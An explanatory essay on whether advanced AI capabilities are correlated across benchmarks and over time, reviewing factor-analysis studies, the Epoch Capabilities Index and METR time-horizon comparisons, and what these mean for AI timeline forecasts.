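# Are advanced AI capabilities correlated, and what does that mean for AI timeline forecasts?

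## What does it mean for AI capabilities to be correlated?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability, which can range from a single skill, such as writing software, to nearly all paid work. Many forecasters break that level down into several capabilities it requires, then ask when AI will have all of them.

A forecaster might think that a given level of AI requires five capabilities, and give each one an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. The chance that all five arrive by then depends on how correlated they are. If they are independent, it is about 33%, the product of the five separate chances. If they almost always arrive together or fail together, it is close to 80%. Studying any single capability further won't show which figure is right, because both are consistent with an 80% chance for each.

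People who call AI capabilities correlated may mean that AI models which do well on one test also do well on others, that different capabilities reach a given standard at nearly the same time, or that one capability arriving early is a reason to expect the others early. These claims need different evidence, and a forecaster can have plenty for one and almost none for another.

### Capabilities, benchmarks and thresholds

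Here, a capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of performance. "Writing software" is too vague to forecast unless we also specify how large the programs are and how often the system must get them right. Researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. One of the best known is MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models now score over 90% on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers.

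A threshold is the level of performance at which a forecaster counts a capability as having arrived, and the arrival date is when the first AI system passes it. Changing the threshold can change the arrival date a lot. In software development, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best systems it covers succeed 50% of the time on tasks that last just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer systems have gone well beyond both figures, but at the time two forecasters could have disagreed about whether the same system could do two-hour programming tasks because one required 50% success and the other 80%.

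A benchmark score is also only a proxy for the capability. Developers may have trained a model on the test questions, which inflates its score. Even without that inflation, benchmarks test models under simpler conditions than real work. The same report describes an AI agent whose code worked but still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. A forecast based on benchmark scores may therefore give too early a date for the capability the forecaster cares about.

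A forecast that involves several capabilities also depends on whether a single system must have them all. The first system to pass the threshold for mathematics may be different from the first to pass the threshold for driving. A single system that can do both can arrive no earlier than the later of those two systems, and it may arrive later still.

### Three kinds of correlation

**Correlation across models** describes how closely models' scores on one test are related to their scores on another. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which ranges from −1 to +1. To calculate it, a researcher multiplies each model's distance above or below the average on the first test by its distance on the second, then averages these products over all the models. Dividing by the product of the two tests' standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread, puts the result on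 the −1 to +1 scale. A value near +1 means that models with higher scores on one test also have higher scores on the other, in close to a straight line, while a value near zero means that one score is little help in predicting the other. The Spearman correlation is calculated the same way, but from the models' ranks instead of their scores.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73, a strong association. Averages can hide weak pairs, however. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all fifteen pairs among six major benchmarks have positive correlations, but the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, is 0.04, or practically zero. Any single correlation in this set deserves some caution because it may be based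 on as few as five models.

**Closeness of arrival dates** means that capabilities arrive at about the same time, which correlation across models does not guarantee. Suppose a company releases models in 2022, 2024 and 2026 that score 30, 60 and 90 on a mathematics test and 10, 40 and 70 on a planning test. The planning score is always 20 points lower, so the correlation is a perfect 1. If a forecaster sets the threshold for arrival at 60 on both tests, mathematics arrives in 2024 and planning in 2026. If the planning threshold were 40 instead, both would arrive in 2024. The gap between the dates depends partly on the forecaster's thresholds, which the correlation coefficient does not take into account.

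Two capabilities are **correlated in a forecaster's uncertainty** if news about when one will arrive should change the forecast for the other. Capabilities can arrive close together without being correlated in this sense. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to translate a rare language in the spring of 2030, because a recording project will supply the necessary data then, and expects a household robot that same spring, because a factory will open. If the recording project finishes three months early, the forecaster has no reason to change the forecast for the robot.

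This third kind of correlation doesn't imply the first either. Suppose one company builds only mathematics models and another builds only driving models. Scores on the two tasks would correlate negatively across the companies' models, since every model that is good at one task is bad at the other. Yet if both companies depend on the same chips, a cheaper chip would bring both arrival dates forward, and an early success in mathematics might be the first sign that this had happened.

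The forecaster with five capabilities needs this third kind, and probability theory has standard terms for it. The marginal probability of an event is its probability taken alone, such as the 80% for each capability. The joint probability is the probability that several events all happen. The conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, and it links the other two:

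P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose capabilities A and B each have a marginal probability of 80% of arriving by 2035. If the arrival of A would not change a forecaster's estimate for B, the joint probability is 64%. If it would raise that estimate to 95%, the joint probability is 76%, although the marginal probabilities are the same. For B to remain at 80% overall, its probability must then fall to 20% in the cases where A does not arrive. Correlation therefore raises both the probability that both capabilities arrive and the probability that neither does.

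Forecasters can't infer this third kind of correlation directly from the first, even though test scores are more plentiful than conditional probabilities. Models improve with time at nearly everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a single capability score for each model, finds a Spearman correlation of 0.880 between that score and release date across 757 models. In a sample that spans several years, any two skills that both improve will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Forecasters therefore need to know what causes the shared improvement and how uncertain that cause is. If two capabilities both depend on spending on computing power, and nobody knows how fast that spending will grow, then the early arrival of one suggests faster growth and so an earlier date for the other. If everyone already knew exactly how spending would grow, this shared cause would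 give forecasters no reason to change the date for one capability when the other arrived early.

### What a timeline forecast predicts

A full timeline forecast gives the probability that the target will have arrived by each of many dates. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, but the spread can matter more. Metaculus is a site that pools its users' predictions on questions such as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In February 2025, the median forecast for that question was October 2027, with a one-in-four chance of arrival before the end of December 2025 and a one-in-four chance of arrival after March 2032.

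The target matters at least as much as the method. At the same time, Metaculus users gave a median of July 2032 for "general AI", a more demanding target. By late July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for the weaker target and October 2032 for the stronger. The dates had moved, but in both years the two targets were more than four years apart, even though a newspaper might well call them by the same name.

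The weaker target combines several capabilities, requiring one unified system to hold a convincing conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and play a classic Atari game. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed that GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had between them done all of these except play the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick's claim is not an official ruling on the question, and it credits three models that OpenAI released over about five years.

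Forecasting targets broadly come in three sizes, the smallest of which is a single skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that by 2030, if current trends hold, AI systems will complete well-defined software tasks that take an engineer several days. It adds that projections for other fields are scarce, and that nobody knows how far the gains will carry over to areas where there is less training data and good work is harder to recognise. Someone forecasting only software skill doesn't need to know whether the gains will carry over.

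A job combines many tasks, and a single missing capability can hold back the rest. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong from around the start of 2025, illustrates this with a calculation. If AI makes a worker ten times faster at half of the job, the worker's total output less than doubles, because the other half takes as long as before. Making the worker a thousand times faster at the first half would add little more.

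The largest target is the essay's subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its author defines as AI that can replace humans cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not yet exist. An AGI forecast has to predict when the last of a very long list of capabilities will arrive, so the forecaster's assumption about correlation can easily matter more than the estimate for any one capability.

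### A package or separate achievements

Many disagreements about timelines reflect two broad expectations about AI capabilities. One is that capabilities share a core, so progress on that core improves all of them at once and they arrive together. The other is that developers must build each capability separately.

*AI Cartography* (2026), a statistical study of benchmarks, expresses the extreme versions of two opposing views as equations for test scores. In both, an AI model's score on a test item equals its underlying ability, multiplied by a weight for that item, plus random error. The "modular view" gives every benchmark its own ability and sets the correlation between any two of these abilities to zero, so skill at mathematics does not help predict skill at following instructions. The opposite view uses a single ability, called a general factor, for every item on every benchmark. Most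 real positions lie between the two. Both equations describe scores across AI models, so neither predicts when AI will reach a given capability.

The LessWrong essay and the comments below it show how the two expectations affect an actual forecast. The essay's author thinks too much of the debate treats capability as a "scalar, one-dimensional variable" that can simply be extended into the future. The essay instead lists abilities that AI still lacked, such as learning continually from experience and handling messy problems without clear right answers, and treats several of them as needing their own breakthroughs. The author counted about one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. Because the author thought AGI would need several more, they found it hard to imagine AGI arriving before the end of 2028 unless a number of other things all went well.

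One commenter replied that the separate obstacles might turn out to depend on "some common factor". In 2015, the commenter wrote, a language researcher could reasonably have expected a system like ChatGPT to take decades, because it seemed to need separate advances in parsing, word meaning, logical inference and knowledge of the world. Instead, these abilities all emerged together as "blessings of scale" when developers trained much larger models on much more text. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, might similarly produce planning, adaptability and tool use together.

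Someone can believe in the package without forecasting an early date. Another commenter, Thane, listed four persistent weaknesses of AI systems: they rarely innovated, they were unreliable, they struggled with unfamiliar problems, and they gained little from extra time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that at least two of these were the same weakness, a lack of the skills needed to work independently over long periods. Thane agreed that the same underlying variables probably drove all four, and had called them a "cluster" for that reason. Kokotajlo thought AI was steadily improving on them but had not yet reached the human level. Thane suspected that existing training methods were not improving them at all, in which case all four weaknesses would persist together.

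## Do models that do well on one test do well on others?

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Researchers have found this in datasets of a few dozen to several hundred models, and the correlations are often higher than those between people's scores on different intelligence tests. The correlations are harder to interpret because most datasets mix old and new models of very different sizes, and newer or larger models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark.

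Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities the scores reflect. Some find one, while others find three, five or more. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and tests they include.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked different. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations between every pair of tests a positive manifold. Spearman thought that a single "general intelligence" explained it. Researchers now study AI with the methods he pioneered, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

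Suppose five models take tests of mathematics, coding and reading, and get the scores in the first three columns of numbers below.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | −2.06 | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 | −1.22 | −1.00 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 70 | 1.22 | −1.00 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 60 | 2.06 | 0.50 |

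The correlation is 0.8 between mathematics and coding, 0.8 between mathematics and reading, and 0.3 between coding and reading. All three are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold.

Principal component analysis summarises such a table by finding the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variation. The researcher first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average (50 here) and dividing by its standard deviation (about 14). Each test then has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3.

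Next, the researcher finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. Here the weights are 0.66 for mathematics and 0.53 each for coding and reading. The resulting sum is the first component. Its variance is 2.29, or 76% of the total.

The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Here it is 0.71 times the coding score minus 0.71 times the reading score, and it captures 23% of the total variation. A third component captures the remaining fraction of a percent.

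The first component has positive weights on every test and orders the models from weakest to strongest. Researchers call this kind of component a general factor. The second component separates model C, which is better at coding than reading, from models B and D, which are better at reading.

These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, and r is not negative, the first component's share of the variance is

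share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With four unrelated tests the share is still 25%, and with ten it is 10%. Chance correlations push it higher when there are only a few models. Researchers check for this with parallel analysis. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation, then recompute the components, and repeat both steps thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled scores.

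Some studies instead use factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a part specific to that test. The factors are meant to explain only the variation that the tests share, and they may correlate with each other, unlike principal components. Some researchers report a factor's share of all the variation in the scores, while others report its share of the variation that the factors jointly explain. The second percentage is always at least as high, so the two aren't directly comparable.

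### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. They believed this was the first study of its kind. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A factor analysis produced three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word in a text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation, respectively. They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

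However, the comprehension factor was correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43). Some changes to a model did seem to improve one ability while weakening another. Developers often give models extra training on following instructions, and models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50).

With only 29 models, the results are fragile. The three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues repeated the work with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and found much the same three groups. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which account for more than three-quarters of the variation in the reasoning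 scores listed in the paper. The other 27 models differ much less from one another, and without the OpenAI pair the reasoning tasks might not have formed a separate factor.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a far larger sample. They started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and cut the list to 591 because many were near copies of each other. They chose twelve tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge.

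The four abilities did not separate as expected. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, and a weaker factor combined reading with specialist knowledge. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50%. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, also well above the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people.

Part of this gap comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them very long tests, and longer tests have less random error, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also all in written language, whereas a full intelligence test for people includes puzzles with shapes and patterns. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between verbal tests in people at 0.55 to 0.60, not far below the 0.63 for models on the shortest tests.

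The sample of tests is also narrow, since nine of the twelve come from the MMLU exam questions. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlate with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are practically one test counted three times. A table like this would show a strong general factor even if models varied widely in skills that MMLU doesn't cover.

### Newer benchmarks and a single index

Correlations remain high in more recent collections, which contain harder and more varied tests, including programming projects and tasks that involve operating a computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch's page counts 17 benchmarks in one place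 and 15 in another, and one paragraph swaps the same-category and different-category figures, but the difference between those figures is small either way.

This agreement is Epoch's reason for combining benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. An average of test scores wouldn't work, because few models have taken the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Instead, Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It assumes that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises:

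expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score about 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 about 73%. Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark because other models have results on both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks.

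The ECI assumes a single ability, so the existence of the index isn't evidence for one. The evidence is how well a single number predicts each model's separate scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that it predicts them well, and a principal component analysis of the underlying data gives a similar result. The first component captures about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights.

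That is lower than the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found, but Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and more numerous, and the share tends to fall as the number of tests rises. Epoch's figure also relies partly on estimates, because many scores were missing and Epoch filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. These estimates can make the data look more orderly than it is, because they follow the pattern of the other scores.

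A weaker second component in the same data separates models by developer. Models that score high on it are relatively good at operating computers and doing office tasks, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five are all Anthropic's Claude models and the bottom five are all OpenAI models, so the post calls the component "Claudiness". Both groups include models from 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the component reflects differences between the companies and their priorities rather than release dates. The component is only borderline significant in parallel analysis, and the remaining components look like noise.

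Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger general factor. They analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. It accounts for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks correlate strongly with it. They see this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

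### Later models are better at almost everything

The most serious objection to all these results is that models improve with time, which makes even unrelated skills correlate in a sample that spans several years. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Imagine two unrelated skills, each of which improves by 10 points a year. Individual models fall above or below the trend by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's luck on one skill has no bearing on its luck on the other. The correlation between the two skills is then

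r = variance from release date / (variance from release date + random variance)

If developers release models evenly over six years, the trend spreads the scores over 60 points, which gives a variance of 60² / 12 = 300. Random variation adds 5² = 25, so the correlation is 300 / 325, or about 0.92. Within a single year, the trend spreads the scores over only 10 points, so its variance is 8.3 and the correlation drops to about 0.25.

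With ten such skills over six years, the first component would account for 93% of the variance, even though the skills have nothing in common except that they all improve over time. A share that high therefore doesn't prove that the skills depend on a shared ability. Nor does a low correlation within one year prove that the skills are separate, because the numbers would be exactly the same if both tests measured a single ability that grew by 10 points a year, with the same random errors. A study of models from one period can show whether some models are better than others of the same age on all kinds of tests.

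Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One of its measures, of how long a task AI can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark in the set covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

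*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, tests the objection. For 19 models scored on all five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeps only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share falls to 77%, and the average correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten pairs of benchmarks remain positively correlated, and the result easily passes parallel analysis.

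Release dates don't fully explain the correlation between tests. They account for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. If two tests had nothing in common except this trend, their correlation would be between 0.47 and 0.72, but the actual average is 0.82. So some models seem to be better than others of similar age at all five tests.

The correction probably doesn't remove all of the effect of release date, though. It uses a straight line, but Krakauer's measure of general ability rises faster from the middle of 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Models released around the same time will therefore tend to be all above the line, or all below it, on every test.

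### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer also analyses models period by period, using four benchmarks: MMLU, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and the programming test HumanEval. The last column below comes from his shuffled data.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Share that shuffled scores reach one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | not given |
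| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | not possible |

He interprets this as a rise and fall in the general factor. In 2023 and early 2024, every laboratory was building larger models and training them on more data, so models differed mainly in how much they had been scaled up. Laboratories then began to specialise, training some models for long reasoning and others for coding or tool use, and the general factor weakened.

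The fall to 64% doesn't show whether the general factor weakened, or even whether one still existed among the four models. Even with seven models, shuffled scores reach 64% one time in twenty, and with four, chance can produce an even higher figure. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the result descriptive.

The earlier drop from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, and in both periods the first component is too large to be due to chance. But the samples are still so small that, for any one pair of tests, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven could easily come from the same underlying relationship.

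The period from April to September 2024 was also shorter than the one before it, at six months rather than about thirteen. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the drop because models within a period are at most about six months apart, but that isn't true of the earlier period. He estimates that scores on MATH rose by 34 points a year, so rising scores had about twice as long to increase the correlations then.

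The tests themselves may account for some of the decline. Once most models score close to the maximum, the differences between them are mostly noise, and noise on one test doesn't correlate with noise on another. Krakauer estimates that scores on MMLU level off at about 94%. As models approach that level, the correlation between MMLU and a harder test could fall even if the abilities behind them remained just as closely linked.

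His description of the data is also inconsistent. At one point he refers to six benchmarks with 28 pairwise correlations, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs, and 28 pairs require eight. Elsewhere he lists eight benchmarks, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.96. The two sets overlap but are different, and the nearly zero correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro appears only in the set of six.

The study by Ilić and Gignac gives better evidence about models from one period, although they did not design it for that purpose. In their wider sample of 2,415 models, the middle half of the dates on which developers submitted models to the site fell within about 99 days. The general factor in that sample was similar to the one among the 591 models, and three months of progress is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.73. Submission dates are only a rough guide to release dates, since a new entry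 may be an adjusted version of an older model. Even so, release date seems to be a much smaller problem here than in collections that cover several years.

### Separating size from ability

Models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size. Developers often sell a small, cheap version beside a large one, and the large one is usually better at everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. If the relationship is linear, size therefore accounts for a little under a third of the variation in general ability. They did not adjust for size before looking for the factor.

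*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) measures how scores correlate across 19 reasoning and language tasks from a large public leaderboard, before and after adjusting for model size. Before the adjustment, the average rank correlation between tasks is 0.64. Correlations for individual pairs range from 0.11 to 0.93, with the highest between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects. Kearns then fits a curve that predicts each task score from the number of parameters, and correlates the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation falls to 0.48, and a few pairs become slightly negatively correlated. The share of variance explained by the largest component falls from about 62% to about 49%.

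So among models of the same size, those that do well on one of these tasks still tend to do well on the others, but less reliably. Size predicts scores on some tasks much better than on others. It accounts for 52% of the variance in scores on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on a logic task about who is lying.

Kearns also proposes a "structured capabilities model" that builds AI model size into the factor analysis. In it, larger size raises each of an AI model's hidden capabilities by a different amount, and these capabilities determine its scores. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the factors explain together. In the structured model, the two largest factors account for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was largely a stand-in for size, and that the structured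 model removes it.

A comparison in the thesis casts doubt on this explanation. The structured model both adds size and transforms the scores to allow for their S-shaped rise. Kearns also ran a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its two largest factors had shares of 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore breaks up almost identically with or without size, so the transformation seems to be responsible. All three main factors in the structured model also remain clearly related to size.

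The structured model predicted high scores on held-out tasks better than an approach based on principal components did. Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated the AI models' capabilities from the others, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the highest 20%. The result supports the idea that several capabilities carry over to new tasks, though it doesn't settle how many there are.

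If making a model larger improves its reasoning, coding and knowledge together, then size is one reason these capabilities are correlated, and adjusting for it will understate the correlation. The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of equal size may have trained on very different amounts of text. The correlation that remains after the adjustment may therefore still partly reflect how much computing power each developer used.

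The studies differ widely in how far they deal with either problem.

| Study | Data | Release date | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Not removed; models span 2020 to early 2023 | Measured, not removed |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Not removed, but submission dates are close together | Measured, not removed |
| Epoch AI, rank correlations | 15 or 17 benchmarks | Not removed; Epoch warns about it | Not removed |
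| Epoch AI, principal components | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | No adjustment described | No adjustment described |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | No adjustment described | No adjustment described |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Straight-line trend removed; separate periods compared | Not removed |
| Kearns | 19 tasks from one leaderboard | Not in the model | Removed with a fitted curve |

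In the two studies that explicitly correct for date or size, the correlations shrink but remain clearly positive, at 0.71 after correcting for date and 0.48 after correcting for size. Neither study corrects for both, and the two figures can't be combined to estimate what would remain if one did, because they come from different models and tests.

### How the choice of tests and models changes the result

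A factor analysis can only find abilities that its tests measure and on which its models differ. Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors, noted that their analysis could not reveal a separate creative ability, for example, because HELM contained no creative writing. More tests tend to reveal more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which analyses 60 models on 44 tasks, splits the broad abilities of the earlier studies into several narrower ones, such as general language understanding.

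Models' scores on an unusual test can be almost unrelated to their scores on other tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing a pattern of shapes. When they presented the puzzles as images, the scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. The models' results on the study's full set of psychological tests, most of which were less unusual for a language model, had a correlation of 0.86 with that average.

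With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result doesn't establish that it is near zero. Still, the result shows why a general factor among popular benchmarks may not extend to a capability that those benchmarks leave out. Developers try to do well on all the popular benchmarks, which may create some of the correlation among them.

The statistics can also make skills look divided when they aren't. Krakauer removes the first component from the scores and correlates what remains. The correlations become negative for seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average of −0.24. He interprets these as trade-offs in which a model gains in one skill at the expense of another.

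But the method would produce negative correlations for almost any set of models. His first component weights all five tests nearly equally, so removing it leaves each model with remainders that add up to about zero. A model with a positive remainder on one test must therefore have a negative remainder on at least one other. When five remainders of similar size add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/4, which is almost exactly what he found.

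The average therefore can't show whether there are trade-offs, but the differences between pairs may still be useful. MATH with GPQA Diamond (a test of graduate-level science) and GSM8K with HumanEval stay clearly positive. They are also the two strongest pairs when Krakauer removes the date trend but not the general factor, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.90. The weakest pair on that measure is GSM8K with GPQA Diamond, at 0.47. This gives some support to his distinction between hard reasoning and reliably carrying out routine steps, though the two groups of skills are still positively correlated.

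The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. These tables include only models with scores on many of the benchmarks. Epoch requires at least eight scores for its principal component analysis, and Burnell and colleagues left out models with too many missing scores. Nearly all the included models are general-purpose language models, which developers build to attempt every kind of task.

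The data don't include systems such as AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own field. If the tables included many specialists that scored zero on every test outside their field, the correlations would be much lower and some would be negative. The positive manifold is a finding about general-purpose models, so it is little help in forecasting a capability that might first appear in a specialised system.

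## Do correlated capabilities reach a given level at the same time?

Even perfectly correlated capabilities can reach a given level years apart, as in the earlier example of the mathematics and planning tests. The gaps between real capabilities vary widely. In 2025, general-purpose models were at fairly similar levels in mathematics, science questions and programming. They were about two years behind in operating a computer, and had made no measurable progress at learning from experience.

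### One index, three thresholds

Suppose three capabilities depend entirely on one index, which is at 150 today and rises by 15 points a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI estimates for the ECI since April 2024. If their thresholds are 150, 165 and 195, the first capability arrives now, the second in one year and the third in three years.

gap in years = difference between thresholds / points gained per year

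If the index rose by 30 points a year, the second capability would arrive in six months and the third in eighteen. At 7.5 points a year, they would take two years and six years. Faster progress brings the dates closer together without making the capabilities more correlated.

If a second capability arrives early, a forecaster who doesn't know how fast the index will rise should still treat that as a sign that the third will be early too.

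A real index rises in steps because it changes only when a developer releases a better model. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, at 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.7. Two capabilities that require scores of 159 and 161 would therefore have arrived on the same day. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June, is 159.3 to 165.8. At 15 points a year, that range covers about five months of progress.

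The example assumes that the forecaster knows the thresholds. Nobody knows what ECI score a model would need to run a household robot, or whether any score would be enough, so forecasters have to look at when AI has reached comparable levels in different fields.

### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, made one such comparison in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Researchers estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that this method is closely related to the one behind the ECI.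 Unlike the ECI, it uses human working time to measure how hard a task is.

METR combined published scores on existing benchmarks with estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| Field | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competition mathematics, science questions, programming contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
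| Operating a desktop computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Measured from the distance between driver takeovers | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon, because longer videos are barely harder | None |

Computer use behaves much like a capability with a higher threshold on the same index. A horizon 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings behind, or 23 months at four months per doubling. METR also puts the lag at about two years. In an Epoch AI example from around the same time, people succeeded about 73% of the time on a set of simple computer tasks that took them a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

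Driving doesn't fit that picture, because its horizon grew at a different speed. Suppose two capabilities both have a one-hour horizon today, but one horizon doubles every four months and the other every 20. The first reaches 16 hours in 16 months, and the second takes 80 months, more than five years longer. On a logarithmic scale, both horizons rise in a straight line, so their correlation over time is still 1.

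These figures are rough. Few of the benchmarks came with good records of how long people took, so METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on school mathematics problems and used his own interview practice to estimate times for programming puzzles. The computer-use estimate depends heavily on a single benchmark, whose creators traced about three-quarters of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The driving figure covers only Tesla, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead.

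METR has not published a newer comparison across fields since 2025. METR (2026) updated its software measurements in January and found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. In September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, still referred readers to the 2025 comparison for other fields. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) repeats the old figure of 40 to 100 for the gap in computer use, which may have narrowed or widened since 2025.

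Similar capabilities can also arrive many years apart. METR notes that computers surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Each result came from a specialised system, so together they are weak evidence about a general-purpose model that improves at many games at once.

Within written office work, the differences seem smaller. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of work task. They found that AI progress is mostly a "rising tide", which gradually improves performance on many tasks, rather than a "crashing wave", which suddenly makes a narrow band of tasks possible. A task ten times as long was only about 7 percentage points less likely to be done acceptably.

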